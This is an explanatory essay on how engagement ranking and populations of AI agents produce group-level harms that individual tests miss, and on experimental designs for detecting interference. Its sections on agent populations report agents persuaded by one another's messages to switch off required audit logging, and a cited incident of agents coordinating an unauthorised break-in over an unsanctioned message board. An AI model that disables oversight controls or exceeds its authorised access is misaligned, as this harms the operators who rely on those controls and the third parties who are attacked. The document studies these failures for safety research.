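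Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a calm post, a 1 per cent chance of retweeting it and a 0.1 per cent chance of getting into an exchange with its author. With weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 75 for an exchange, these actions add 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.075 = 0.135 to the post's score. For a provocative post, the chances are 4, 1 and 0.4 per cent, which add 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.3 = 0.33. The provocative post ranks higher, although the user is less likely to like it.

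X released newer ranking code in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X exposes algorithm secrets*. A model based on Grok, the company's language model, now predicts users' actions, but X still describes the final score as a weighted combination of the predictions.

### What users click on and what they want

Engagement can be an inaccurate measure of what a person wants. This is an ordinary fault in a proxy, not a group-level effect, because it would do harm even if the platform had only one user.

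*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tests for this fault on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers collected the top ten tweets that the platform's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets without knowing which feed each came from.

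The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and were more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to political opponents (0.24). They also made readers feel worse about the other political side (0.17). Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall (0.06) but liked the political ones less (0.18), even though Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer.

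Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan. But hostility fell almost entirely because the feeds contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A platform that knew exactly what each user wanted could therefore still show each side posts attacking the other. This result is exploratory, because the team had only about 20 tweets per user, half of them selected by Twitter's engagement ranking.

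The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a 2026 experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues in which 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people stated their beliefs about the topics before and after reading three of the posts. People who read posts popular with their own political side rated them as more insightful, but ended up with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than people who read posts chosen in any of the other ways tested. This is again partly a fault in the individual score, because readers' ratings were a poor guide to what they learned. But the loss of agreement between the two sides is a group outcome that no single reader's rating could measure.

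### How separately ranked feeds affect one another

Changing everyone's feed gives creators, the people who write posts, a reason to write differently, whereas changing a single user's feed does not. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes creators moving towards topics and formats known to get high engagement, such as emotional or sensational ones.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models engagement-based ranking as a game in which creators choose how much quality and how much clickbait to put into a post. Both raise engagement, but clickbait takes less effort and makes the post worse for the user. Users ignore any post that would leave them worse off.

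Suppose a plain post is worth 1 to a user, each unit of quality adds 1, and each unit of clickbait subtracts 1. If adding clickbait takes no effort, a creator competing for engagement will add it until the post is worth 0, however good it was to begin with. If the platform instead chose at random among the posts worth opening, creators would gain nothing from either quality or clickbait, and users would get plain posts worth 1 each.

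Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking posts by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations, and can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Engagement can be lower because the ranking changes which posts creators make, although for any fixed set of posts, ranking by engagement gets the most engagement from every user.

Matching users with subjects they like can have a similar effect. In the model in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), creators have no reason to make an effort if the platform shows each viewer content from their favourite category regardless of quality, so quality collapses. The platform can do better by giving higher-quality content a larger audience, even if some of the extra viewers get content that is not worth their time. The larger audience motivates creators to make better content, which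 other viewers value more. The best policy for the group can therefore give some individuals a worse feed.

Evidence from newspapers shows that creators respond to ranking in practice as well as in these models. Facebook changed its ranking in December 2013 and August 2014 to show users more high-quality news. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) compared German newspapers' Facebook posts with their print editions around these changes. The political viewpoints in each newspaper's posts became about half a standard deviation less concentrated. In this case the response was an improvement, because Facebook had changed what its ranking rewarded.

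Cheap AI-generated video could make the problem worse. *After One-Click Video* (2026) presents a toy model in which a platform tests new videos on a few viewers and promotes those that do well. If the number of new videos triples and all the added ones are designed to do just well enough to pass the test, good videos make up about 7 per cent of those promoted. This result depends heavily on the assumption that every added video passes.

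Users also affect one another directly by replying. Suppose each hostile post prompts an average of 0.5 further hostile posts, each of which prompts 0.5 more. Counting the original, one hostile post then results in 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 hostile posts in total. If the platform ranks hostile posts higher for everyone and the average rises to 0.6, the total becomes 2.5. If the platform changes the ranking for only one user, that user may write an extra reply, but everyone else keeps replying at the old rate.

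Retraining can add to these effects, because the platform's model learns from behaviour that its earlier rankings influenced. Suppose two posts are equally good, but the platform shows only one to its first 1,000 users. That post collects clicks while the other collects none, so the retrained model is more likely to show the first post to the next 10,000 users, whose feeds now depend on the first group's clicks.

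Retraining can also make a system look better without improving anyone's feed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) notes that a system can improve its measured results by driving away users whose behaviour is hard to predict. A system that is 90 per cent accurate for 80 users and 50 per cent accurate for another 20 has an average accuracy of 82 per cent. If ten of the less predictable users leave, the average rises to nearly 86 per cent, although no prediction has improved.

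### Experiments that changed people's feeds

The largest early experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some consenting users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the study covered 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December.

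Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. But the researchers detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

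One explanation is that people's political attitudes are fairly stable. Tech Policy Press, in *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's roles in the US 2020 election*, notes that briefly changing one source of information while the others stay the same often has no measurable effect. Another explanation is that ranking had already changed the users before the experiment began.

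Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found support for the second explanation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the team could measure the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off. The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points.

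| Share of users who | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Called investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. The ranking showed people more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. Some users then followed conservative activists, whose posts would have stayed in their feeds after the ranking was switched off. An experiment that only switches a ranking off can therefore miss a lasting effect of switching it on.

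The asymmetry may also arise because users who started with the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they may have reacted differently for reasons the team did not measure. Neither switch changed affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. A shift in political opinion is a change in public debate that an engagement score does not measure, though it is not in itself a harm.

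In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how much users saw of one kind of content instead of changing the whole ranking. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in a web browser. A language model labelled a political post as hostile if it expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, a browser extension spent a week moving hostile posts down in some users' feeds and adding hostile posts to others'.

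Moving hostile posts down reduced the number that users saw by 91 per cent and made them feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding hostile posts made users feel 2.5 degrees colder. Both effects were statistically significant but imprecise, and the first could be anywhere between about 0.2 and 4.1 degrees. The researchers found no significant change in time spent on X or in how often users liked and shared posts, though a larger study might detect small changes.

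*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Some ranked posts higher for qualities such as compassion or reasoning, while others added news or posts likely to interest supporters of both parties. The analysis covered 9,386 people, of whom at most 3,739 answered the final survey.

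On average, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in users' warmth towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. They had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose by about 20 seconds a day on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, so a platform that relied on their ratings might reject a ranking that reduced hostility between users.

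The reduction in polarisation could be due to chance. The team had specified ten main outcomes in advance, and if none of them had changed and the tests were independent, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one passing the usual 5 per cent threshold. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the size of the change was close to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

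### Why changing a few feeds does not settle the question

Suppose a new ranking adds one minute a day to the time each user who has it spends on a platform. As more users get it, creators make more clickbait, and every user, with either ranking, loses 0.02 minutes a day for each 1 per cent of users who have the new one. The table shows the change from before the new ranking, in minutes a day.

| Share of users with the new ranking | Users with the new ranking | Users with the old ranking | Difference |
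|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.98 | −0.02 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 100% | −1 | – | – |

The experiment correctly measures a benefit of one minute even when half the users take part, yet giving everyone the ranking leaves each user a minute worse off. The creators' response affects both groups equally, so it cancels out in the comparison. Randomising whole communities instead of single users can capture some of this interference, but many creators write for audiences in several communities.

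The same problem affects the experiments on hostile content. Participants read posts by creators who were writing for millions of people with unchanged feeds. Milli and colleagues note that even their chronological feeds may have contained posts written to do well in Twitter's ranking, so their comparison may understate the ranking's long-term effect. Stray and colleagues say that their design cannot estimate the effects of changing every user's feed, though they expect that this would reduce polarisation further. The reduction could be smaller than they expect if creators learned to write hostile posts that the classifier missed.

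There is strong evidence that engagement ranking changes what people see, but much weaker evidence that it harms public debate through group-level effects. Garz and Szucs show that newspapers respond to ranking, but measured the newspapers' posts, not the effect on readers. The experiments on users mostly measured how each person's own feed affected them.

The null results still limit how large some group-level effects are likely to be. If creators wrote fewer hostile posts, readers would mainly notice the change in their feeds. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all such posts and changed feelings by about two degrees in a week, so a similar change caused by creators would probably also have a small effect in the short term. A much larger effect would require years of exposure, or changes that reach people outside their feeds, such as politicians adapting their speeches to what spreads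 online. Stray and colleagues think creators' incentives, including those of politicians and journalists, could matter more than the effects they measured, but none of these experiments tested this.

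## Populations of agents that were tested one at a time

Developers usually test a model on its own. They ask it questions, count the biased or harmful answers, and release it if the count is low enough. After release, many copies of the model may read one another's output. Each copy is then an individual, the single-model test is the proxy, and the behaviour of the population is the group outcome.

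*Collective misalignment* is unwanted behaviour in a population of AI agents that does not appear when the agents are tested one at a time. It can arise without the conflicts of interest that can lead separately rewarded agents to drain a reserve or crowd a road for their own gain. It can appear even when all the agents receive the same reward, or no reward at all, because each agent's output becomes part of what the others read. An ordinary test of one agent does not include that material.

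### A word that no agent preferred

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* using the naming game, a standard way to examine how a group settles on a shared word without a leader.

1. A program picks two agents at random from the population.
2. Each agent chooses one of two words, such as "her" or "his", without seeing the other's choice.
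3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Both agents remember the result, along with their last few rounds (five at most), and the program picks another pair.

Each agent receives a prompt to maximise its own points in a game with one partner. The prompt does not mention a population. An agent that uses a common word matches its partners more often, so a word that becomes more common than the others tends to spread until every agent uses it.

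The researchers tested four models on 11 pairs of words, and every population consisted of copies of one model. They measured individual bias by how often a model chose a word when its memory was empty, and collective bias by how often a population ended up agreeing on that word. In 1,000 runs with 24 agents, populations of GPT-4o and of Llama 3.1 showed three patterns:

- Interaction strengthened an existing preference for "Mexican" over "American".
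- Agents that were neutral between "White" and "African" usually agreed on "African".
- Agents that preferred "straight" to "gay" usually agreed on "gay".

For example, suppose an agent picks word A or word B with equal probability when its memory is empty. After a match it repeats its word, and after a mismatch it picks A 60 per cent of the time. Testing the agent before it has played would reveal no bias. But if two such agents play only each other, they will agree on A about 60 per cent of the time. In a very large population with changing partners, the share choosing A rises from 50 to 55 per cent after one round and 89 per cent after ten, and A always becomes the shared word.

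Now suppose that agents with no memory pick B 60 per cent of the time. A pair will still agree on B slightly more often than on A, but a very large population will always agree on A.

Flint and colleagues found the same dependence on size. Llama's preference for "straight" reversed only in groups of six or more. As populations grew, they agreed on the same word more often, until the outcome was certain. That took two agents when Llama chose between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 when QwQ-32B chose between "Black" and "White". Early luck can decide the outcome in a small group, but it averages out in a large one. However, large Llama populations often failed to agree on two of the word pairs.

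These biases can be detected in single agents. With two words and five remembered rounds, an agent has only 1,365 possible memories. The researchers measured each model's choice for every one of them and used those measurements to simulate populations. The results closely matched experiments in which the models answered every round. A tester could therefore have predicted the collective bias by giving one model enough of these memories. The ordinary test doesn't reveal the bias because it uses only an empty memory.

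Another objection, made by Barrie and Törnberg (2025) in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, is that the agents in an earlier naming-game study by three of the same researchers might have been reproducing published research. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game in which repeating a successful choice was the best move.

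Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the earlier study, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). When they asked models whether they faced one player or a population, every answer was one player. Knowledge of the game may explain why agents agree on a word, but it does not easily explain which word they choose. In the group-size study, two models settled on "her" and two on "his", although their individual preferences were nearly identical. The words a model favours presumably come from its training, but that makes little difference to someone deploying it.

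### Following the majority

In the naming game, agents score points for agreeing. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) removed that incentive in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. Each of 50 copies of a model held one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, a program picked one agent, showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents exchanged no arguments and remembered nothing, not even their own last answer.

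Their choices closely followed a formula that physicists use for magnets:

chance of choosing A = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, β is how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is the model's own leaning, which is positive if it favours A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The table shows the chance that an agent chooses A when β is 2.

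| Agents now supporting A | Weak leaning towards A (h = 0.1) | Strong leaning towards A (h = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 30% | 23% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% | 77% |

With the weak leaning, the group has two stable states, one with nearly everyone supporting A and one with nearly everyone supporting B. It reaches the first if more than about 40 per cent of agents support A at the start, and the second if fewer do. With the strong leaning, A wins from any starting point. A group has two stable states when β is 2 and h is between about −0.27 and 0.27, but never when β is 1 or less.

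In groups of copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the effect of the starting split depended on the topic. Evenly split groups always moved towards "gender self-identification", but when 90 per cent of the copies began with "biological sex classification", nearly every group stayed there. On energy, groups moved to "renewable energy" from every starting point tested.

De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. The share of pairs with two stable states was over 60 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a Gemini model and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. To check the formula, they took 20 pairs per model and started groups with 95 per cent of agents opposing the model's leaning. The formula correctly separated the pairs on which groups kept the opposing majority from those on which they returned to the model's leaning.

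These percentages measure the share of questions on which a group could get stuck, not how often groups do. The researchers supplied the opposing majorities themselves, and a population that starts near an even split will usually follow its own leaning. They also call a group misaligned whenever it settles on the opposite of that leaning, which may not be the worse opinion. Some of the pairs, such as cats and dogs, have no right answer. An agent that sees only a list of other agents' opinions also has little other information on which to base its choice.

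The wording of the prompt matters too. De Marzo and colleagues found the same S-shaped curve with all five versions they tried, but β and h changed enough that some pairs could gain or lose their second stable state. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) reports a larger effect. Populations of GPT agents aligned when they read a summary of the group's state but not when they saw histograms, while Claude agents did the reverse when they influenced one another more strongly.

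Less restricted experiments support the general pattern that agents follow majorities. *Physics of Agents* (2026) simulated about 10,000 communities whose agents discussed a question over a network for eight rounds. According to *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a similar model from physics reproduced communities that stayed indifferent, split or agreed, and used the agents' first opinions to predict how the communities would develop. The evidence for the pattern is therefore fairly strong, but a figure such as 60 per cent applies only to one prompt and one list of opinions.

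### The same warning for everyone

Agents can also affect one another without reading one another's messages. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day. Each road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone used it, so the average travel time was lowest, at 60 minutes, when the agents split evenly. Each agent received its own recent travel times and one of four daily messages.

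| Daily message | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning | 95 minutes |

The warning said many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. About 96 per cent of the agents then stayed on the other road. When 47 agents use one road and three use the other, an agent on the crowded road travels for 95 minutes and could cut this to 26 if it were the only one to switch. All ten populations were still stuck after 100 rounds.

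Switching would also have shortened the group's average journey, so conflicting interests do not explain why the agents stayed. A tester who showed the warning to one agent would probably find its answer sensible, because avoiding a road that others are about to join is good advice unless every agent follows it.

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in 12 groups of 20. Average travel time was about 62 minutes whether the groups received the travel times or the tip with the warning. The people differed much more from one another than the agents did. In comparable groups of 20 that received the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the recommended road in fewer than a tenth of the rounds, while 11 of 120 people did. Some people took it nearly every time, so the two roads stayed balanced.

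Another 240 people played in mixed groups, all with the warning.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People's travel time | Agents' travel time | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

People gradually learned to take the road that the agents avoided. This kept the group average well below the 96-minute average of all-agent groups, but the agents bore most of the remaining congestion. If agents like these chose routes for real users, those users would have the longer journeys.

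The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the recommended road more often, but added only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively, to their average journeys. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering cut its travel time under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But reasoning did not always prevent the problem, as GPT-6 Luna got stuck at its default reasoning setting even with the tip alone. The prompts also asked every agent to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the behaviour. The comparison with people is less exact than the comparisons between messages, because people earned a bonus for short journeys and played at a different time.

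### Alike but not always cooperative

Copies of a model often respond alike to the same information, as the road experiment shows. De Marzo and colleagues compared different models and found that most leaned the same way on most questions, and that models from the same family were especially similar. Similar output in a deployed population does not prove that agents influenced one another, because, as *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, they may all be responding to the same news or the same task.

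Copies of an agent do not always cooperate with each other. In the public goods experiments by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, some groups of seven copies kept most of their tokens. Breeders who select among copies cannot lower the average, but that result is about which traits selection favours. It does not imply that a copy will take its neighbours' scores into account during a game.

Cooperation can also change while the weights stay the same. *The Memory Curse* (2026) measured how often models cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, varying the number of past rounds they could see. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it saw one past round and 25 per cent when it saw 80. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time at both lengths. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents based on Qwen3 and Phi-4 needed repeated interaction and competition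 between groups to keep cooperating. Agents with the same weights are therefore likely to make similar choices, but those choices may be selfish.

### Safety instructions in sixteen languages

If collective misalignment comes from how agents respond to one another, instructing each agent to behave safely may not prevent it. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) tested this with simulated groups of ten people in a residential facility. Over 15 turns, an authority figure put them under growing pressure, including sexual coercion and punishment of those who resisted. Some agents received an extra instruction, always in English, to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people.

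Fukui scored each group with a "collective pathology" index, which rises with private thoughts and sexual content in the agents' messages and falls with protective remarks. In the first study, of 150 simulations, instructing all ten agents instead of none lowered the index in English from 1.27 to −1.22 but raised it in Japanese from −0.52 to 1.00. Fukui attributes the difference to the kind of protection the agents offered. About 89 per cent of protective remarks in Japanese appealed to group harmony, compared with 41 per cent in English, where agents more often defended a particular person or proposed changing the procedure.

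A larger study covered 16 languages and 1,174 simulations. In its first stage, the index fell in eight languages and rose in the other eight, which included Japanese, Dutch, Italian and French. Over the full study, the instruction clearly lowered the index in the eight languages where it had first fallen, but the overall rise in the others was not statistically significant. In a final study of three models, the improvement in English appeared in all three, but the reversal in Japanese depended on the model.

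The results are good evidence that a safety instruction tested in English may work less well in another language, but much weaker evidence that it does harm. The difference between the two sets of languages came entirely from private thoughts, which agents wrote in brackets or between asterisks, and having more of them does not necessarily mean worse behaviour. Refusals in Japanese are evidence against harm. When the authority figure ordered silence, 74 per cent of agents refused in fully instructed groups, compared with 52 per cent in groups without the instruction. These still count as refusals, although Fukui objects that they were general appeals that did not confront anyone.

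The index also relied on keyword lists, and no native speakers reviewed the translations. Interaction may not have caused the reversal. In mixed Japanese groups, the agents with the instruction scored worse than those without it, so the instruction may simply have changed how each agent wrote. Every simulation used a group, so the study cannot rule this out.

### Tracing a violation to several messages

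Suppose an agent must keep audit logging switched on. One colleague reports that a second system now stores the logs, and another reports that logging is delaying an urgent repair. Neither message breaks a rule, so a filter that checks one message at a time would pass both, but together they may persuade the agent to switch logging off.

Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, developed a method for finding messages that make the deciding agent more likely to take a forbidden action. The method removes messages from the conversation and measures how much that likelihood falls. It also measures how much each message raises the likelihood on its own.

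| What the agent needs to see | Smallest removal that stops it |
|---|---|
| Message A | A |
| Both A and B | A or B |
| Either A or B | A and B |
| A, with either B or C | A |

Repeated support, in the third row, is easy to miss, because removing either message alone changes nothing and so both look harmless.

Chidichimo first planted messages in conversations about tasks such as backups and payments. In the 1,670 conversations that qualified for the main test, agents broke the rule 93 per cent of the time. Removing the single most necessary message reduced this to 45 per cent, and removing the group the method chose reduced it to 6 per cent. When three interchangeable messages supported the violation, 99 per cent of the violations remained after one message was removed, and 10 per cent remained after the chosen group was removed.

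Agents then wrote their own messages while preparing to install software. They switched off the required logging in 503 of 2,400 decisions. The rate was 40 per cent when they had an incentive to switch it off and 13 per cent under neutral conditions. When their task was to approve requests instead, they broke no rules in 1,800 decisions.

The method could analyse 485 of the violations, and 61 per cent of these had repeated support. Removing the chosen messages lowered the violation rate in these cases from 98 to 9 per cent and raised the share of correct decisions about the installation from 20 to 79 per cent. In 74 per cent of the cases, the messages behind the violation included one from another agent. These results are better evidence of a collective cause than a high violation rate alone, because the agent's decision changed when Chidichimo changed what it had read.

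The method identifies the information that supports a decision, but not whether the decision is wrong. Chidichimo also applied it to recorded games of Among Us, in which players try to identify and vote out impostors. Removing the selected information reduced votes against the original innocent player from 89 to 39 per cent, but most of the new votes still went to innocent players. It also reduced correct votes against an impostor from 92 to 54 per cent.

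A strong language model that reads the whole conversation can do much of what Chidichimo's method does. In the planted conversations, GPT-6 Astra found the exact group of messages in 2,516 of 2,520 cases, and removing the messages it chose left 3 per cent of violations. In the conversations that agents wrote themselves, both approaches left 9 per cent. Chidichimo's method removed half as many messages, but agents made the correct installation decision more often after Astra's removals (89 against 79 per cent).

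Scale remains a problem for the method. Most of the planted conversations had 10 to 50 messages, and the removals worked less well in longer conversations. Chidichimo cites a much larger case from July 2026, in which agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators identified about 1,200 communicating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

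## How group-level effects are detected

Tracing messages can explain a bad group decision afterwards. To find out beforehand whether a change will help, companies usually run an *A/B test*, giving the change to a random half of their users and comparing the two halves. This works well unless users affect one another, in which case the result can be badly wrong.

### How an A/B test goes wrong

Suppose 1,000 sellers on a website each sell 50 items a week. The website gives 500 of them a badge that makes their listings stand out. Buyers buy the same number of items overall, but some switch to sellers with the badge. Those sellers now sell 55 items a week and the others sell 45, so the measured gain is 10 items per seller. When the website gives every seller the badge, no listing stands out and each seller is back to 50.

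The sellers without the badge were supposed to show what sales would have been if the badge did not exist, but the badge had lowered their sales. Statisticians call this *interference*. Half of the measured gain of 10 came from extra sales by sellers with the badge, and half came from sales lost by sellers without it.

The website's total sales stayed at 50,000 items a week throughout. Watching the total would have helped, but sales also change with the season and the economy, and there is no second copy of the website to compare it with. The remedies below all create such a comparison.

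### Randomising whole markets

If the sellers are spread over 20 towns whose residents shop only locally, the website can give the badge to every seller in ten towns and to none in the other ten. Sellers average 50 items a week in both sets of towns, so the experiment correctly measures an effect of zero.

Real markets rarely have such clear borders. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that created approximate ones on the home-rental site Airbnb. The researchers grouped homes that the same guests tended to view in one search session. For six days in March 2019, some homes had higher platform fees than others. The researchers assigned the fees home by home in a quarter of the clusters and gave every home in a cluster the same treatment in the rest.

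| | Assigned home by home | Assigned by cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 647,377 | 1,955,405 |
| Effect of higher fees on bookings per home | −0.345 | −0.277 |
| Standard error | 0.013 | 0.012 |

Airbnb multiplied the bookings by an undisclosed constant, so only the ratio between the two effects is meaningful. About 20 per cent of the first effect was due to interference (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 11 to 29 per cent). Guests who found one home too expensive could book a cheaper one nearby, which widened the gap between the two groups. The true share is probably higher, because guests also compare homes in different clusters.

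The drawback is a loss of statistical power, meaning the ability to detect a real effect. The cluster design needed three times as many homes to reach about the same precision. Homes in one cluster tend to have good and bad weeks together, so each additional home adds less information. A standard formula for groups of equal size is

effective number of units = actual number ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. With 20 towns of 50 sellers and a correlation of only 0.05, the 1,000 sellers provide as much information as about 290 independent ones.

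Interference is harder to detect when the treatment is milder. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) also reports a test of a new version of Airbnb's price suggestions, which many hosts ignored. The best estimate was that interference accounted for 54 per cent of the effect measured home by home. But even with about 4.6 million homes, the researchers could not rule out that interference accounted for none of the effect.

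On Airbnb, interference exaggerated a real effect, but Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, found a case in which it reversed the result. They studied a new algorithm for showing promoted videos on Weixin Channels, a large Chinese video platform. For eight days, they divided viewers, creators and about a million videos at random into three closed markets. One market used the new algorithm for half of its creators, one for all of them and one for none.

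On one of three measures of viewer engagement, comparing creators within the mixed market showed a statistically significant improvement, but comparing the other two markets showed a significant decline. In the mixed market, the treated videos received 56 per cent of the views instead of 50, and they reached a different kind of viewer. A platform that relied on the usual within-market comparison would have adopted the worse algorithm.

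Closed markets give viewers fewer videos to choose from, and a platform that runs hundreds of experiments at once cannot divide its users separately for each one. A small market may also behave differently from the whole platform. Zhan and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict which video would win each slot, then used it to simulate one market in which every creator had the new algorithm and another in which none did. The results were close to those from the closed markets on all three measures.

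This method suits a platform that sets the rules of competition, but it is harder to apply where people decide whom to copy or buy from. Eight days is also too short for either method to show whether creators would start making different videos.

### Varying the share treated

Instead of treating all or none of each group, an experimenter can treat different shares of different groups. In a *randomised saturation design*, as *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) defines it, the experimenter first assigns each group a share at random and then picks that share of its members at random. In the badge example, the changes in weekly sales would be:

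| Share of sellers with the badge | With the badge | Without the badge | Difference | Average for all sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 10% | +9 | −1 | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | +5 | −5 | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | +1 | −9 | 10 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The difference between sellers with and without the badge stays the same whatever share of sellers has one, as in the earlier example of time spent on a platform. The third column shows the interference, because sellers without the badge do worse as more of their neighbours get one.

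*Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects Using Exposure Contrasts* (2024) divides such results into direct, indirect and total effects. Here the direct effect is 10, the difference a badge makes to a seller when the share of sellers with badges stays the same. Going from no badges to badges for everyone has an indirect effect of −10, so the total effect is zero. This indirect effect is what a seller receives from all the other sellers. In animal breeding, the same term means the effect one animal has on each of its group mates.

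*Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) provides statistical tests that compare untreated members of groups with different shares of treated members. One tests whether there is any interference. Another tests whether the effect on each member stays within a limit chosen in advance. The second is often more useful because a little interference may not matter.

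These designs usually assume that groups do not affect one another, which is false if buyers in one town start shopping in the next. An experimenter can also miss a threshold like the one in Manheim's fishing example by testing only shares below it.

### Switching a whole system on and off

Some systems, such as a single delivery network, cannot be divided. The operator can instead run a *switchback experiment*, switching the change on and off for everybody at randomly chosen times and comparing the periods. If the website gave all its sellers the badge on some days and removed it on others, sales would be the same on both kinds of day.

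The main difficulty with switchback experiments is that effects carry over from one period to the next. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) analyses systems in which the influence of past states fades at a steady rate. To halve its error in such a system, a standard switchback has to run eight times as long, compared with four times as long for an experiment without carryover. Discarding the data from just after each switch restores most of the lost efficiency.

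Statistical power is again a problem, because a company that chooses at random each day for four weeks has only 28 assignments, even if it records a million sales. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains that precision depends on the number of assignments. Longer periods reduce carryover but leave fewer assignments. Holtz and colleagues considered switchback designs a poor fit for Airbnb, where guests often return over days or weeks before they book.

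Carryover can last indefinitely in a population of AI agents that has settled on one opinion or one road. Researchers in a laboratory can erase the agents' memories and start again from the same state with and without the change, but an operator whose agents already serve real customers usually cannot.

### Estimating direct and indirect effects

The experiments above measure how a change affects a group. Breeders also want to know which animals help or harm the others, and they work this out from records of which ones were caged together.

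*Using pooled data to estimate variance components and breeding values* (Peeters, Ellen and Bijma, 2013) analysed survival records of 12,944 hens that lived four to a cage. In one of the two lines, it estimated the variance of direct effects, V(D), at 705, the variance of indirect effects, V(I), at 104, and their covariance, Cov(D, I), at 59. Each hen had three cage mates, so the variance of total effects is 705 + 6 × 59 + 9 × 104 = 1,995, nearly three times the variance of direct effects.

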